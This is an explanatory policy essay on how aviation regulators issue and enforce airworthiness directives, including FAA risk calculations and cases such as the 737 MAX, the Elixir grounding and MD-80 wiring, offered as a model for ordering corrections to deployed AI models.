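# Airworthiness directives as a model for ordering fixes to deployed AI

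## What is an airworthiness directive, and why do type certificates not expire?

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to inspect, restrict or correct aircraft already in service. A regulator issues one after finding an unsafe condition, meaning a danger in one product that probably exists or will develop in others of the same design. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Directives cover engines, propellers and smaller equipment as well as whole aircraft. They are the main legal tool of continued airworthiness, the work of keeping certified aircraft safe for as long as they fly.

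Aviation needs airworthiness directives because nobody can learn everything about an aircraft before it enters service. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) face a similar problem, since large numbers of people use a model after its release and faults emerge that testing missed. A regulator could in principle respond with a corrective directive for AI, a binding order to correct a stated danger in a deployed model or system. How well the aviation approach would suit such orders depends on its details, starting with what a regulator approves.

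### Design, aircraft and operator

An airline flight requires separate approvals for the design, the aircraft and the airline. A type certificate approves a design and covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design. An airworthiness certificate approves one physical aircraft. The airline also needs permission to operate, which in the United States comes with a document called operations specifications. An aircraft with a badly repaired wing can lose its airworthiness certificate while the design keeps its type certificate, and an airline can lose its permission to operate even if its aircraft are sound.

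Under *§ 21.181 Duration* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a standard airworthiness certificate lasts as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its maintenance follows the FAA's rules. A type certificate has no fixed end date. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 21.51* (2024), it stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity* explicitly grants type certificates for "an unlimited duration", provided that the holder keeps to the design rules and nobody surrenders or revokes the certificate.

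Some approvals do expire. The FAA grants provisional type certificates for designs that have not finished full certification, and under eCFR's *§ 21.77 Duration* these last 24 or 12 months, depending on the class. Experimental airworthiness certificates for research and development last three years. As a rough rule, regulators set end dates where the evidence is still thin, though amateur-built aircraft, which never go through type certification, normally get certificates without an end date.

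These rules include no reason for leaving the expiry date off a full type certificate, but one is easy to infer. An approved design stays the same until someone applies to change it, so an examiner who checked the same drawings against the same requirements ten years later would mostly reach the same answer. Knowledge about the design changes when parts crack, a factory turns out a bad batch, or a component fails in a way no engineer had thought of, and these events don't follow a schedule. The Elixir, a French two-seat trainer, received US certification in July 2025, and regulators grounded it in October 2026. The Dassault Falcon 50, a business jet designed in the 1970s, became the subject of a directive in 2026 over a manufacturing fault in some landing-gear parts. A ten-yearly renewal would have missed both problems, or caught them only by luck.

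Expiry would also be less precise than a directive. It would affect every aircraft of the design, whereas a directive can apply only to aircraft fitted with parts that have listed serial numbers. The weakness of tying oversight to events is that someone has to notice and report them, whereas a renewal date arrives even if no one has noticed a problem.

### What Part 39 says

The American rules on directives are in Part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 14 CFR Part 39. eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* has fourteen sections, most of them a question with an answer of a few lines.

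To issue an airworthiness directive under section 39.5, the FAA must find both that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same type design probably have it or will develop it. The second finding separates a directive from an ordinary repair. If a pilot bends a wing in a hard landing, that aircraft is unsafe, but the damage is not evidence about the rest of the fleet. Part 39 does not set a figure for how large the danger must be, and the FAA decides that case by case, partly through risk calculations.

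Whoever operates the product must comply with the directive (§ 39.7), and each flight made without the required work is a separate violation (§ 39.9). Each directive is a regulation, since the FAA publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as an amendment to § 39.13.

A directive can require inspections, conditions and limits on use, or any other action needed to resolve the unsafe condition (§ 39.11). Many directives combine these. In April 2026, the FAA ordered operators of certain Embraer business jets to immediately inspect and test an actuator that moves part of the tail (AVweb, *FAA Issues Emergency AD For Embraer Praetor, Legacy Jets*). Any aircraft that showed a fault had to stay out of service until it had a new actuator and passed another test. Operators also had to report their inspection findings, so the order produced data on the fleet as well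 as repairs.

Aircraft depart from their original design as owners modify and repair them. Under Part 39, a directive applies to every product it identifies, even if the owner has altered the area the directive covers (§ 39.15). If the alteration interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance, and must either show that the alteration removed the danger or propose specific steps to address it (§ 39.17).

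Owners of unmodified aircraft can use the same procedure. Anyone may propose a different fix or deadline if it gives an acceptable level of safety (§ 39.19). The operator normally sends the proposal to its principal inspector, who may add comments before forwarding it to the manager of the FAA office named in the directive. The operator may use the alternative only after that manager approves it. A directive is therefore stricter about the result than about how to achieve it, but anyone who wants to depart from it must show that the alternative is safe enough.

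An aircraft that needs work before it may fly again can be far from a repair facility, so § 39.23 makes an exception for the flight there. Some operators already have this authority in their operations specifications, and others can apply for a special flight permit. The FAA may add requirements, refuse the permit if the aircraft cannot safely make the trip, or rule out such permits in the directive itself.

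### Who does the work

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of the type certificate, usually the manufacturer, is responsible for reporting failures and defects, developing design changes that correct an unsafe condition, and building the correction into new production. The FAA decides whether to order the correction after a safety review by a panel called a Corrective Action Review Board. Owners and operators make the correction on their aircraft.

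Information about faults mostly flows from industry to the regulator. EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?* describes a process in which an operator reports a problem to the design holder, which investigates. If the problem could recur on other aircraft, the design holder informs EASA and suggests a remedy. EASA reviews the data, may require changes to the proposal, and issues the directive once it has agreed on the action. Maintenance and production companies also have reporting duties, so the regulator may receive several reports of the same fault from different sources. Even so, much of the diagnosis and most of the engineering come from the company that designed the product, which has the best data but also the most to lose from an expensive fix.

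The design holder usually acts before the regulator by publishing a service bulletin, which gives owners instructions for a check or a change. A bulletin is compulsory only if a directive or another rule makes it so. Directives often do this by incorporating the bulletin into their text. If the bulletin and the directive conflict, the operator must follow the directive (§ 39.27).

The Elixir case shows how a directive differs from a manufacturer's recommendation. An Elixir crashed at Rochefort on 1 October 2026, killing both pilots. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La flotte d’Elixir clouée au sol* (2026) reports that the manufacturer first recommended that all operators ground their aircraft. On 2 October, EASA issued a directive suspending all operations from the following day. The practical advice hardly changed, but once the directive took effect, an operator who flew would be breaking the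 law.

### Three routes to a directive

The FAA normally publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule. If the danger is too urgent for that, it can adopt a rule immediately and ask for comments afterwards, as it did in March 2026 with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026). The fastest route is an emergency directive, which the FAA sends directly to registered owners and operators and which binds them as soon as they receive it. The agency then publishes the directive in the Federal Register and asks for comments. EASA also issues directives with or without consultation, and it normally treats a case as an emergency if operators must act within 30 days.

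EASA used the slower process for the Falcon landing gear. After a report of a manufacturing lapse, investigators concluded that high temperatures during production might have oxidised some torque links, the hinged arms that stop the lower part of a landing-gear leg from twisting. Dassault published service bulletins on 30 October 2025. EASA consulted on a draft directive in December, received no comments, and issued *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0012* (2026) on 19 January. Operators must replace the landing gear before an affected part passes 7,100 flight cycles (one cycle is one take-off and landing), so a part with few flights behind it can stay in use for years.

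About a year after Dassault's bulletins, the FAA proposed a directive of its own. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that the proposal covers 683 US-registered aircraft, although the FAA estimates that at most 178 have affected parts. The wider coverage makes sense because mechanics move landing gear between aircraft, and the proposal also restricts where they may install the suspect parts. The FAA estimated that each affected aircraft would need up to $300,000 of new equipment plus $3,060 for 36 hours of labour. Rebuilding the gear with new torque links would cost $48,990 in parts. The maximum cost for all 178 aircraft is about $53.9 million, some of which Dassault's warranty may cover. The FAA is taking comments until 28 December. Neither regulator had identified an accident or a failure in service from this defect, so they based their finding of an unsafe condition on engineering evidence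 about what the parts might do.

EASA grounded every Elixir ever built, about 60 aircraft, after a fatal accident and before much engineering evidence was available. AVweb's *EASA Grounds Elixir Fleet After Fatal Accident* notes that EASA skipped its full consultation and named no specific technical failure. A week after the crash, according to aerokurier's *Elixier-Crash*, French investigators reported that the aircraft had lost its left landing flap in a low turn during a production test flight. The pilots lost control and fired the rescue parachute too late for it to open properly. Investigators did not yet know why the flap had come off.

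The FAA followed with what AVweb called an emergency directive, which covers an estimated three aircraft on the US register and generally prohibits even ferry flights. The agency could not estimate the cost of compliance because no approved inspection or modification existed. It described the order as an interim action, which limits the danger while the cause or the final fix is still unknown. Comments are open until 27 November. The two-part test in § 39.5 evidently does not require the FAA to know how a failure happens. It was enough that the unsafe condition could exist or develop in other Elixirs, and a blanket ban was the only order available. Such a ban is easier to impose on three small trainers than on a fleet that carries a country's passengers, and EASA describes groundings as extremely rare.

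### From one country to the next

Both cases began with EASA because both aircraft are European. A design's home regulator, in what aviation law calls the State of Design, usually acts first because the manufacturer reports to it, and other regulators then follow. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, acted first on the Embraer jets, and the FAA and the European and Canadian authorities took similar action.

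The FAA and EASA use different legal mechanisms to follow foreign directives. The FAA writes its own directive under Part 39, usually relying on the home regulator's safety finding. The European rule is closer to automatic. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, explains that a directive from the State of Design applies to an imported aircraft on an EU register unless EASA decides otherwise before the directive takes effect. The American method leaves the decision with the FAA but can take longer. EASA's Falcon directive took effect on 2 February 2026, and the FAA's version will still be a proposal when its comment period closes at the end of December.

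EASA's directives have much the same legal structure as the FAA's. EASA issues them under 21.A.3B, and separate rules on continuing airworthiness, M.A.301 and M.A.303, forbid anyone to operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires. EASA can approve alternative methods of compliance if the applicant gives adequate evidence for them.

### Terms for AI models

A developer can change an AI model's behaviour by changing its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, rather than by replacing a physical part such as landing gear. Retraining means any further training that changes a deployed model's weights, including fine-tuning on a small set of examples. A developer may also run a safeguard classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers, and can replace it without changing the main model's weights.

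Who holds the weights also matters. The developer or a cloud company keeps a hosted model's weights on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and change the model. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, people running older copies can ignore it, as aircraft owners can ignore a service bulletin that no regulator has made compulsory.

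## How does a regulator decide that an aircraft in service is unsafe?

Finding an unsafe condition usually begins with a report that a part broke or a system behaved oddly. Most of these reports never lead to a directive. The FAA has to pick out the few that point to a danger shared by aircraft of the same design. For large aircraft, it does this partly by calculating how many people the fault would probably kill if nobody ordered a fix.

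### Where the reports come from

A rule called 14 CFR 21.3 requires manufacturers to report defects. Airlines and repair stations file service difficulty reports under separate rules. Operators also send monthly summaries of smaller mechanical problems that diverted, cancelled or interrupted a flight. These sources appear in FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the agency's internal order on how its engineers should get from a report to a decision.

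Some reports are voluntary. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, the FAA offers enforcement-related incentives to encourage employees of airlines and other certificate holders to report safety problems, even when they may have broken a rule. NASA runs a separate reporting system for pilots, controllers and other staff. Accident investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cover far fewer events but provide much more detail.

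All of this depends on candid reporting. If crews see a fault ten times and report it twice, the FAA will calculate a failure rate five times too low. FAA *Order 8010.2A* (2024), which covers service difficulty reports, states that their usefulness for finding hazards depends on both the quantity and the quality of the data.

### From report to review board

A senior engineer, or a group that includes one, first sorts the incoming reports. If a danger is urgent, the FAA starts an emergency directive immediately and does the full risk analysis afterwards. If an existing directive deals with the problem, the engineers link the new report to it. They close cases of negligible risk but keep the records, because a run of similar events might later show a trend. An individual engineer investigates each remaining case.

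The engineer calculates the risk and compares it with a guideline for the type of aircraft. The Corrective Action Review Board must review any case where the risk exceeds two-thirds of the guideline, and any proposal for a directive, however low the risk. Before the board's review, a risk specialist who did not do the analysis checks its assumptions. The board includes at least three other engineers and people who know how the aircraft is built, flown and maintained. If the board cannot reach consensus, the manager of the responsible FAA office decides. If the risk exceeds the guideline and the FAA decides to do nothing, the manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

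Some manufacturers do the risk analysis themselves under an agreement with the FAA, which then reviews it. Under the FAA order, the local office decides how thorough that review is.

### The calculation

For airliners and other large aircraft, the FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the FAA introduced TARAM in 2011, engineers relied mostly on their own judgement, except for engine problems, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The FAA released a revised handbook for public comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a parts manufacturers' association. The formulas and limits below come from that draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*.

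For a fault that strikes at a steady rate, the basic formula is:

**Expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO**

F is the number of faults per flight hour. U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft (the handbook writes it as Σ), and T is the number of days. Multiplying these four gives the expected number of faults. CP is the conditional probability that a fault leads to an accident of a particular kind. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the number of deaths divided by the number of people on board in past accidents of that kind. EO is the average number of people the aircraft can carry, including crew.

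Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 3 million hours. If a fault occurs once per million flight hours and 1% of faults cause an accident, the fleet would average three faults and 0.03 accidents a year, or one accident about every 33 years.

Suppose also that each aircraft carries 180 people, that the fleet will fly for another 25 years, and that the accident is an uncontrolled crash. The handbook gives a fatal injury ratio of 0.68 for such a crash. The expected totals before the fleet retires are then 0.75 accidents and about 92 deaths, compared with the handbook's guideline of three deaths for aircraft of this size.

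A passenger on one of these aircraft would still be very safe. TARAM calculates individual risk, the chance that a given person on board dies per hour of flight, by multiplying F, CP and FIR. Here the result is 6.8 in a billion, about one-fifteenth of the guideline of 1 in 10 million. The fleet figure is high because the fleet will fly 75 million more hours.

Conversely, suppose that five small airliners each have 2,000 hours left before retirement, and that a fault with the same 1% chance of causing a crash occurs once every 10,000 hours. The fleet will fly so little that its total risk stays below the guideline, but each passenger faces about seven times the acceptable individual risk. The FAA calculates both figures so that it does not overlook a dangerous aircraft because the fleet is small.

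| Risk | 150 or more people on board | Fewer than 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, over its remaining life | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |
| One person, if no one orders a fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Same |
| Whole fleet, until the fix is in place | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |
| One person, until the fix is in place | Consider urgent action at 1 in 1 million per flight hour; no commercial passenger flights above 1 in 100,000 | Same |

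The weighted event measure counts each accident as the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Without this adjustment, a fault in a small aircraft would look minor just because fewer people were on board. The two fleet limits are equivalent for an aircraft carrying 150 people, since 3 divided by 150 is 0.02.

These numbers do not bind the FAA. The handbook describes them as guidance for decisions, and the draft policy statement says that TARAM alone does not determine whether a condition is unsafe. The FAA still makes the legal finding under the two-part test in Part 39.

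### How long a fix may take

The third row of the table helps set the deadline. In the invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft, expected deaths accumulate at about 3.7 a year, so the fleet would reach the limit of three in roughly ten months. Those ten months start when the review board decides that the FAA must act. In that time the manufacturer has to design the fix and produce the parts, the FAA has to issue the directive, and airlines have to do the work. Because airlines repair aircraft throughout the compliance period, only half of that period normally counts toward the ten months under the handbook.

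If that cannot happen in ten months, the FAA can order an interim action, such as repeated inspections. The FAA draft also tells engineers to correct the danger as soon as reasonably practical and to treat the limit as a maximum. The limit drops from three deaths to one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline. The invented fleet would then have about 100 days to correct the danger.

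### A capacitor above the ceiling panels

The handbook works through a fictional case in which a capacitor short-circuits in an entertainment control unit mounted above the cabin ceiling. Nine units have failed in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. One of the nine burned through its case. The engineer assumes that one in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrolled fire, and that nine in ten such fires would bring the aircraft down. Multiplying these three proportions gives a 0.5% chance that a short circuit ends in a crash.

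Over the fleet's remaining 33 years, the result is 0.03 weighted events, above the guideline of 0.02. The FAA would therefore normally issue a directive. It could use the ordinary process of proposal and comment, because the expected risk over the two years allowed for the fix is only 0.003.

The count of nine failures is reliable, but the figure of one fire in 20 is an estimate based on engineering judgement. At one in 40, the fleet risk would be 0.015, which is below the guideline, though the case would still go to the review board under the two-thirds rule. The handbook's own worksheet gives the figure as one in four, which would make the risk five times higher, but the final result uses one in 20. A single estimate can therefore decide whether a fault counts as a safety issue, yet the spreadsheet treats it the same way as the nine recorded failures.

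In its draft, the FAA tells engineers to use their best estimate without adding extra caution, on the grounds that inflated risks would draw limited resources away from worse problems. It also tells them to test their assumptions against history. If a calculation implies that several aircraft should have crashed already and none has, some input is too pessimistic.

### What the calculation needs

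TARAM works best when the FAA knows how many aircraft have the fault and how long they have flown. Manufacturers' service bulletins often list the affected aircraft, and airlines keep records of flight hours. This information is harder to find for private aircraft, so the FAA order suggests looking at sales listings such as Trade-a-Plane, which give the hours on an airframe.

Reliable counts of flight hours are useful even if nothing has failed yet, because without them a lack of failures is almost no evidence that a fault is rare. For a fault with no recorded cases, the handbook suggests estimating the rate by dividing 0.693 by the total hours flown. A fleet that has flown 10 million hours without the fault would get an estimated rate of about 7 per 100 million hours.

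The method also requires causes that recur regularly. The basic formula assumes that parts of any age are equally likely to fail and that mechanics replace a failed part with one just as likely to fail. Metal fatigue gets worse with use, so engineers use a different calculation that accounts for each aircraft's age and the chance that nobody notices the crack in time. In the handbook's example, ground staff had found all three known cracks in a cargo aircraft's wing structure because fuel was leaking. The analyst therefore put the chance of missing a crack at 1 in 20.

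A design error is present on every aircraft from the first day, so the handbook's method is to count some other event that must happen before the error becomes dangerous. Deliberate interference is even harder to fit into this method, because past failure rates are a poor guide to when someone will attack. Under the FAA's order, possible cyberattacks go to specialists, who may take the case out of the normal process.

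### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a design error of the kind just described. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it.

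On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on recognising the problem and switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The directive did not name MCAS or change the software. False readings were as likely as before, so the directive could reduce the risk only if pilots reacted correctly.

About a month after the crash, the FAA formally assessed the risk and, based on the result, let the MAX keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. In TARAM's terms, the event to count was a faulty sensor reading, and the conditional probability depended largely on the chance that the crew would fail to recover, which is hard to estimate. If the 1% in the invented fleet were the share of crews who failed to recover, and the true figure were 10%,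 the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.03 to 0.3 a year with the same hardware.

During certification, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond quickly. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but left out the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. The NTSB criticised this omission in September 2019. Pilots in the real emergencies had to find the right procedure amid several alarms.

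An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, the UK and EASA acted on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. On 13 March Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft. The United States grounded it hours later, after satellite data and crash-site evidence pointed to similarities between the two flights. The FAA used an emergency order of prohibition, which is a separate legal tool from an airworthiness directive.

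This reversed the usual pattern, in which a design's home regulator acts first. The FAA wanted data linking the accidents, while other authorities considered two crashes of a new aircraft within five months enough reason to ground it. On the evidence available on 11 March, the other authorities' view looks stronger. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, and any analysis that had made continued flight look acceptable now had to account for a second crash. Under TARAM's own check against history, analysts would have needed new inputs.

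The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In November 2020, after a public comment period, the FAA lifted it and issued a directive that listed what airlines had to do before each aircraft could return. They had to install new software that compares both sensors and keeps MCAS from acting when the two disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The directive also required a warning when the sensors disagree, changes to some wiring, new procedures, a sensor test and a flight without passengers. The FAA required new pilot training separately.

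The 2018 directive left the false reading just as dangerous and instructed crews to deal with the consequences. The 2020 software stops most false readings from causing a dive, so safety depends much less on how fast a pilot reacts.

### The National Academies' review

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM in 2020 after questions about the assessment made between the two crashes, as reported in Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA declined to discuss that assessment, according to The Columbian, so the committee could not examine it with the people responsible for it. The review is therefore much better evidence about the method than about what went wrong in 2018.

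The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations. The committee found that the methodology, known as TARAM, had no proper way to assess how reliably flight, cabin and maintenance crews would perform their tasks, and it called for methods to analyse software reliability. Both gaps are directly relevant to the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty software left pilots as the remaining protection. The committee also criticised the FAA for using only judgement to assess faults that could disable several systems at once.

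Another criticism was that neither the handbook nor the FAA's order explained how to account for uncertainty in the inputs, some of which came from limited data or engineers' estimates. Engineers sometimes changed one input to see how the result changed, but they did not calculate the effect of several being wrong at once. The National Academies wanted decision-makers to see a range, such as a confidence interval, alongside the single estimate.

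The FAA had also put few resources into the method. It had one recognised TARAM expert and no formal training course, and its offices used different versions of the analysis. Manufacturers and airlines held much of the data, and no explicit agreement required them to provide it in time for a TARAM analysis.

The FAA has since changed parts of the process. Its order now recommends testing the assumptions when uncertainty is high, especially if the possible harm is severe. Engineers must share what they learn about pilots' responses with the officials who certify aircraft, so that those officials can correct bad assumptions in later designs. A 2020 law also requires the FAA to inform Congress of the TARAM findings after a fatal accident involving a large passenger or cargo aircraft, if a design fault will probably require a directive.

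The 2025 draft handbook only partly addresses uncertainty. It lists human reliability as an input worth testing, but advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs and warns against setting every input to its worst value at once. This advice prevents exaggerated worst cases but does not provide the combined estimate of uncertainty that the committee asked for. That estimate would matter most for a fault like the one in the MAX, where both the sensor failure rate and the estimate of pilots' reactions are doubtful.

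## How is a directive carried out, and what happens when the first fix falls short?

After the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it has to tell operators what to do and by when. A deadline can leave the danger uncorrected for too long, or arrive before enough parts are available. Instructions that seem clear to the manufacturer's engineers can also confuse the mechanics who follow them. If the first order proves inadequate, the FAA replaces it with another.

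### Setting the deadline

The risk limits in the FAA's handbook cap how long large aircraft may wait for a fix, but the FAA has some discretion to set a shorter deadline. According to GAO's *Management Improvement Needed in FAA’s Airworthiness Directive Program* (1990), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, FAA engineers set deadlines by considering how severe the danger was, whether parts were available and what the work would cost the industry. The deadlines ranged from immediate action to several years.

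Whether a directive sets its deadlines in flights, running hours or calendar time depends on the danger. Pressurising the cabin strains the fuselage on every flight, so a 2004 directive on cracks in older versions of the Boeing 737 based its schedule on flights. It required an inspection every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG). Engine wear depends more on running hours. Corrosion continues even in a parked aircraft, so a calendar limit suits it better.

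Some directives set two limits and apply whichever comes first. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Honeywell International Inc. Engines* (2023) dealt with engines that could lose thrust when an aircraft climbed into warmer air, a fault that became more likely as the engines wore. On one model, operators had to install new control software or new control units. They had 12 months or 400 flight hours for engines that had run more than 5,000 hours, 18 months or 600 flight hours for those with 3,000 to 5,000, and 24 months or 800 flight hours for those with fewer. Each pair works out to about 400 flight hours a year, so an aircraft that flies more than that reaches the hours limit first, and one that flies less reaches the calendar limit first.

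### Turning a bulletin into law

The FAA usually makes a manufacturer's bulletin compulsory through incorporation by reference. The airworthiness directive (AD) cites a particular edition of the bulletin, which then becomes part of the regulation. This saves the agency from rewriting technical instructions, but it can make every detail of the bulletin binding, including steps that have little to do with safety. The *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009), by the AD Compliance Review Team of FAA officials, industry representatives and independent experts, recommended that bulletins separate the critical steps from those where an airline can use its normal methods.

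The FAA can also order a result and leave the method open. The Honeywell directive required operators to replace the faulty software or units and cited the company's bulletins only as guidance. It defined acceptable software as any version other than the faulty one. Bombardier, an aircraft manufacturer, wanted the directive to name the approved version. The FAA refused because its wording would also cover later approved versions, so operators would not need to request an alternative method of compliance for each one.

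References to other documents can make a directive hard to read. A 2025 directive on Airbus helicopters requires US operators to follow EASA's directive, with twelve listed exceptions, and EASA's directive in turn relies on Airbus's instructions. One member of the public called this confusing and asked for a stand-alone document. The FAA replied that federal rules explicitly permit the practice, that it is efficient, and that the documents are available online. The reply shows that the practice is legal, but a mechanic still has to read several documents together.

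### Comments before the rule

Public comments can catch mistakes before they become law. In the Honeywell proposal, the FAA gave the wrong version number for the faulty software, and Honeywell and Bombardier both pointed this out. Duncan Aviation, a maintenance company, warned that readers could mistake "hours time-in-service" for the engine's total age, so the FAA changed the deadlines to flight hours. Bombardier also questioned the labour estimate, which the FAA explained and kept. The FAA estimated a cost of $425 per engine for new software, but $109,469 per engine for a second model that needed new control units.

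The FAA's comment period is a late stage at which to object that a manufacturer's instructions are impractical. Airlines therefore have the Lead Airline Process, in which they help the manufacturer write a bulletin and try it on an aircraft in service before the FAA proposes a directive. The AD Compliance Review Team found that participants often failed to start this process as intended, partly because they lacked resources. In some cases, the manufacturer's instructions were not available when the FAA opened the comment period, so airlines had less time to comment on the work itself.

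### Doing the work and recording it

An airline converts a directive into its own work orders, prepares kits of parts and schedules the work on each aircraft before the deadline. The team recommended a trial in which a technician follows the work order while engineers watch without helping, to reveal unclear instructions. The airline then records the completed work and keeps the documents that prove it.

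The AD Compliance Review Team's *Airworthiness Directive 2006–15–15 Process Review* (2009) put the number of new directives for large aeroplanes at 200 to 250 a year, compared with GAO's estimate of about 200 in 1990. Old directives remain in force, so an airline with 500 aircraft might have to manage more than 3,000 of them, according to the review.

Later maintenance can also undo a completed fix. Suppose a directive specifies one route for a bundle of wires, while the airline's standard manual allows several. A mechanic who works on the same area years later may follow the manual correctly and put the aircraft back in violation. The team advised manufacturers to avoid fixes that can be undone this way. Where that is impossible, airlines can mark the modified area and inspect it again during later maintenance.

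### Approving a different method

Operators request alternative methods of compliance to use different parts or procedures, to correct errors in the instructions, or to get more time. An approval can apply to one aircraft, one airline's fleet or every aircraft of a model. The manufacturer usually requests approvals that cover a whole model, so airlines don't each have to make the same request.

For structural work, the FAA often authorises staff at the manufacturer to approve alternatives, although the team found that it did not do this for wiring and other systems. An operator normally needs approval before the directive's deadline. If an operator later discovers that its work accidentally departed from the directive, the FAA can approve the work afterwards, but the operator remains responsible for every flight it made in the meantime.

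### When inspection is no longer enough

The 2025 Airbus directive replaced one from 2021 that required operators of several AS350 and AS355 helicopters to repeatedly clean part of the tail fin and inspect it for cracks. If the upper fin broke off in flight, the pilot could lose control. Inspections could prevent this only if mechanics found each crack in time, but Airbus had not yet developed a stronger fin.

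After another crack appeared on an AS355NP, EASA temporarily reduced the maximum speed of all AS355 helicopters. Airbus designed a reinforced upper fin, and EASA required it in a directive of 12 July 2024. That directive refers to four earlier ones, the oldest from 2017.

The FAA then superseded its 2021 directive, meaning it replaced the old text in the regulations with a new directive. The new directive still requires the inspections until the operator installs the reinforced fin, which ends both the inspections and the speed limit. Regulators call such a fix a terminating action. The FAA estimated the cost at $213 per inspection and $26,975 per fin, or about $17.5 million to put new fins on the 650 helicopters on the US register.

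The FAA proposed this change in August 2025, and it took effect on 12 January 2026, exactly 18 months after EASA issued its directive. In an order on how it handles foreign directives, the FAA (2022) acknowledged that delays in issuing its own versions may increase the risk to the public.

### Twenty years of MD-80 wiring

The first two fixes for wiring in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a twin-engine airliner, also fell short. In 1986, airlines reported two cases of electrical arcing at the connector to a hydraulic pump. In August 1987, a service bulletin recommended a new connector fitting, but two more reports of arcing followed. Engineers found that the wires were pulling on the connector's pins, and a second bulletin in December 1990 recommended more flexible sleeving. Airlines later reported three cases of shorted wires, one of which caused a fire in the wheel well. A third bulletin came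 out in May 2001.

The FAA proposed a directive in June 2003. Comments revealed significant technical problems with the third bulletin, so Boeing, which had taken responsibility for the design, wrote another. The FAA consulted twice more and published the directive in July 2006, twenty years after the first reports. By then, the FAA (2006) was warning that arcing near the fuel tanks could contribute to an explosion. Airlines had until 5 March 2008 to inspect the wires and protect them from chafing.

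Many airlines had already modified some of their aircraft under the voluntary bulletin. Their mechanics may have used standard wiring practices, which allowed more variation than the directive did. When the bulletin became mandatory, some airlines only checked their paperwork before recording the work as complete. The instructions had faults too. An earlier illustration showed the tape over the sleeving, while the text put the sleeving over the tape, and a parts kit included a size 8 nut for a size 10 screw.

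The disclosure in March 2008 that Southwest Airlines had flown 737s without the crack inspections described above led the FAA to audit compliance across the industry. Some inspectors measured the MD-80 wiring with rulers to check that the ties were exactly one inch apart, which they would not normally have done. According to the AD Compliance Review Team, the wiring dispute led several airlines to cancel about 3,450 flights between late March and mid-April. DOT OIG's wider count, also covering several airlines, was 4,198 cancellations and nearly 700 grounded aircraft since the start of the audit. AIN's *DOT Report Says FAA Should Avoid 'Nasty Shocks'* (2008) reports that an independent review called the problems at Southwest and American Airlines a "perfect storm" for the FAA.

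The AD Compliance Review Team later sorted the MD-80 findings by how well the work met the directive. In nearly two-thirds of them, the airline had complied and any discrepancies were trivial. In nearly one-third, the work differed from the instructions but the FAA accepted that it met their safety purpose, sometimes after the airline had redone part of it. Only a few involved unacceptable work or a fix that had come undone, and no airline had missed the work entirely. The team judged that inspectors in a calmer atmosphere would easily have passed 70% of the cases that needed an alternative method.

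Airlines requested alternative methods for about 70 technical issues, but the approval process had become confused. The FAA's Los Angeles office first told Boeing that any approval needed clearance from the agency's lawyers, and later that requests had to go through headquarters. Several airlines undermined the sharing of approved solutions by asking the FAA and Boeing not to tell them what other airlines had requested. They feared that inspectors would use such lists to look for violations.

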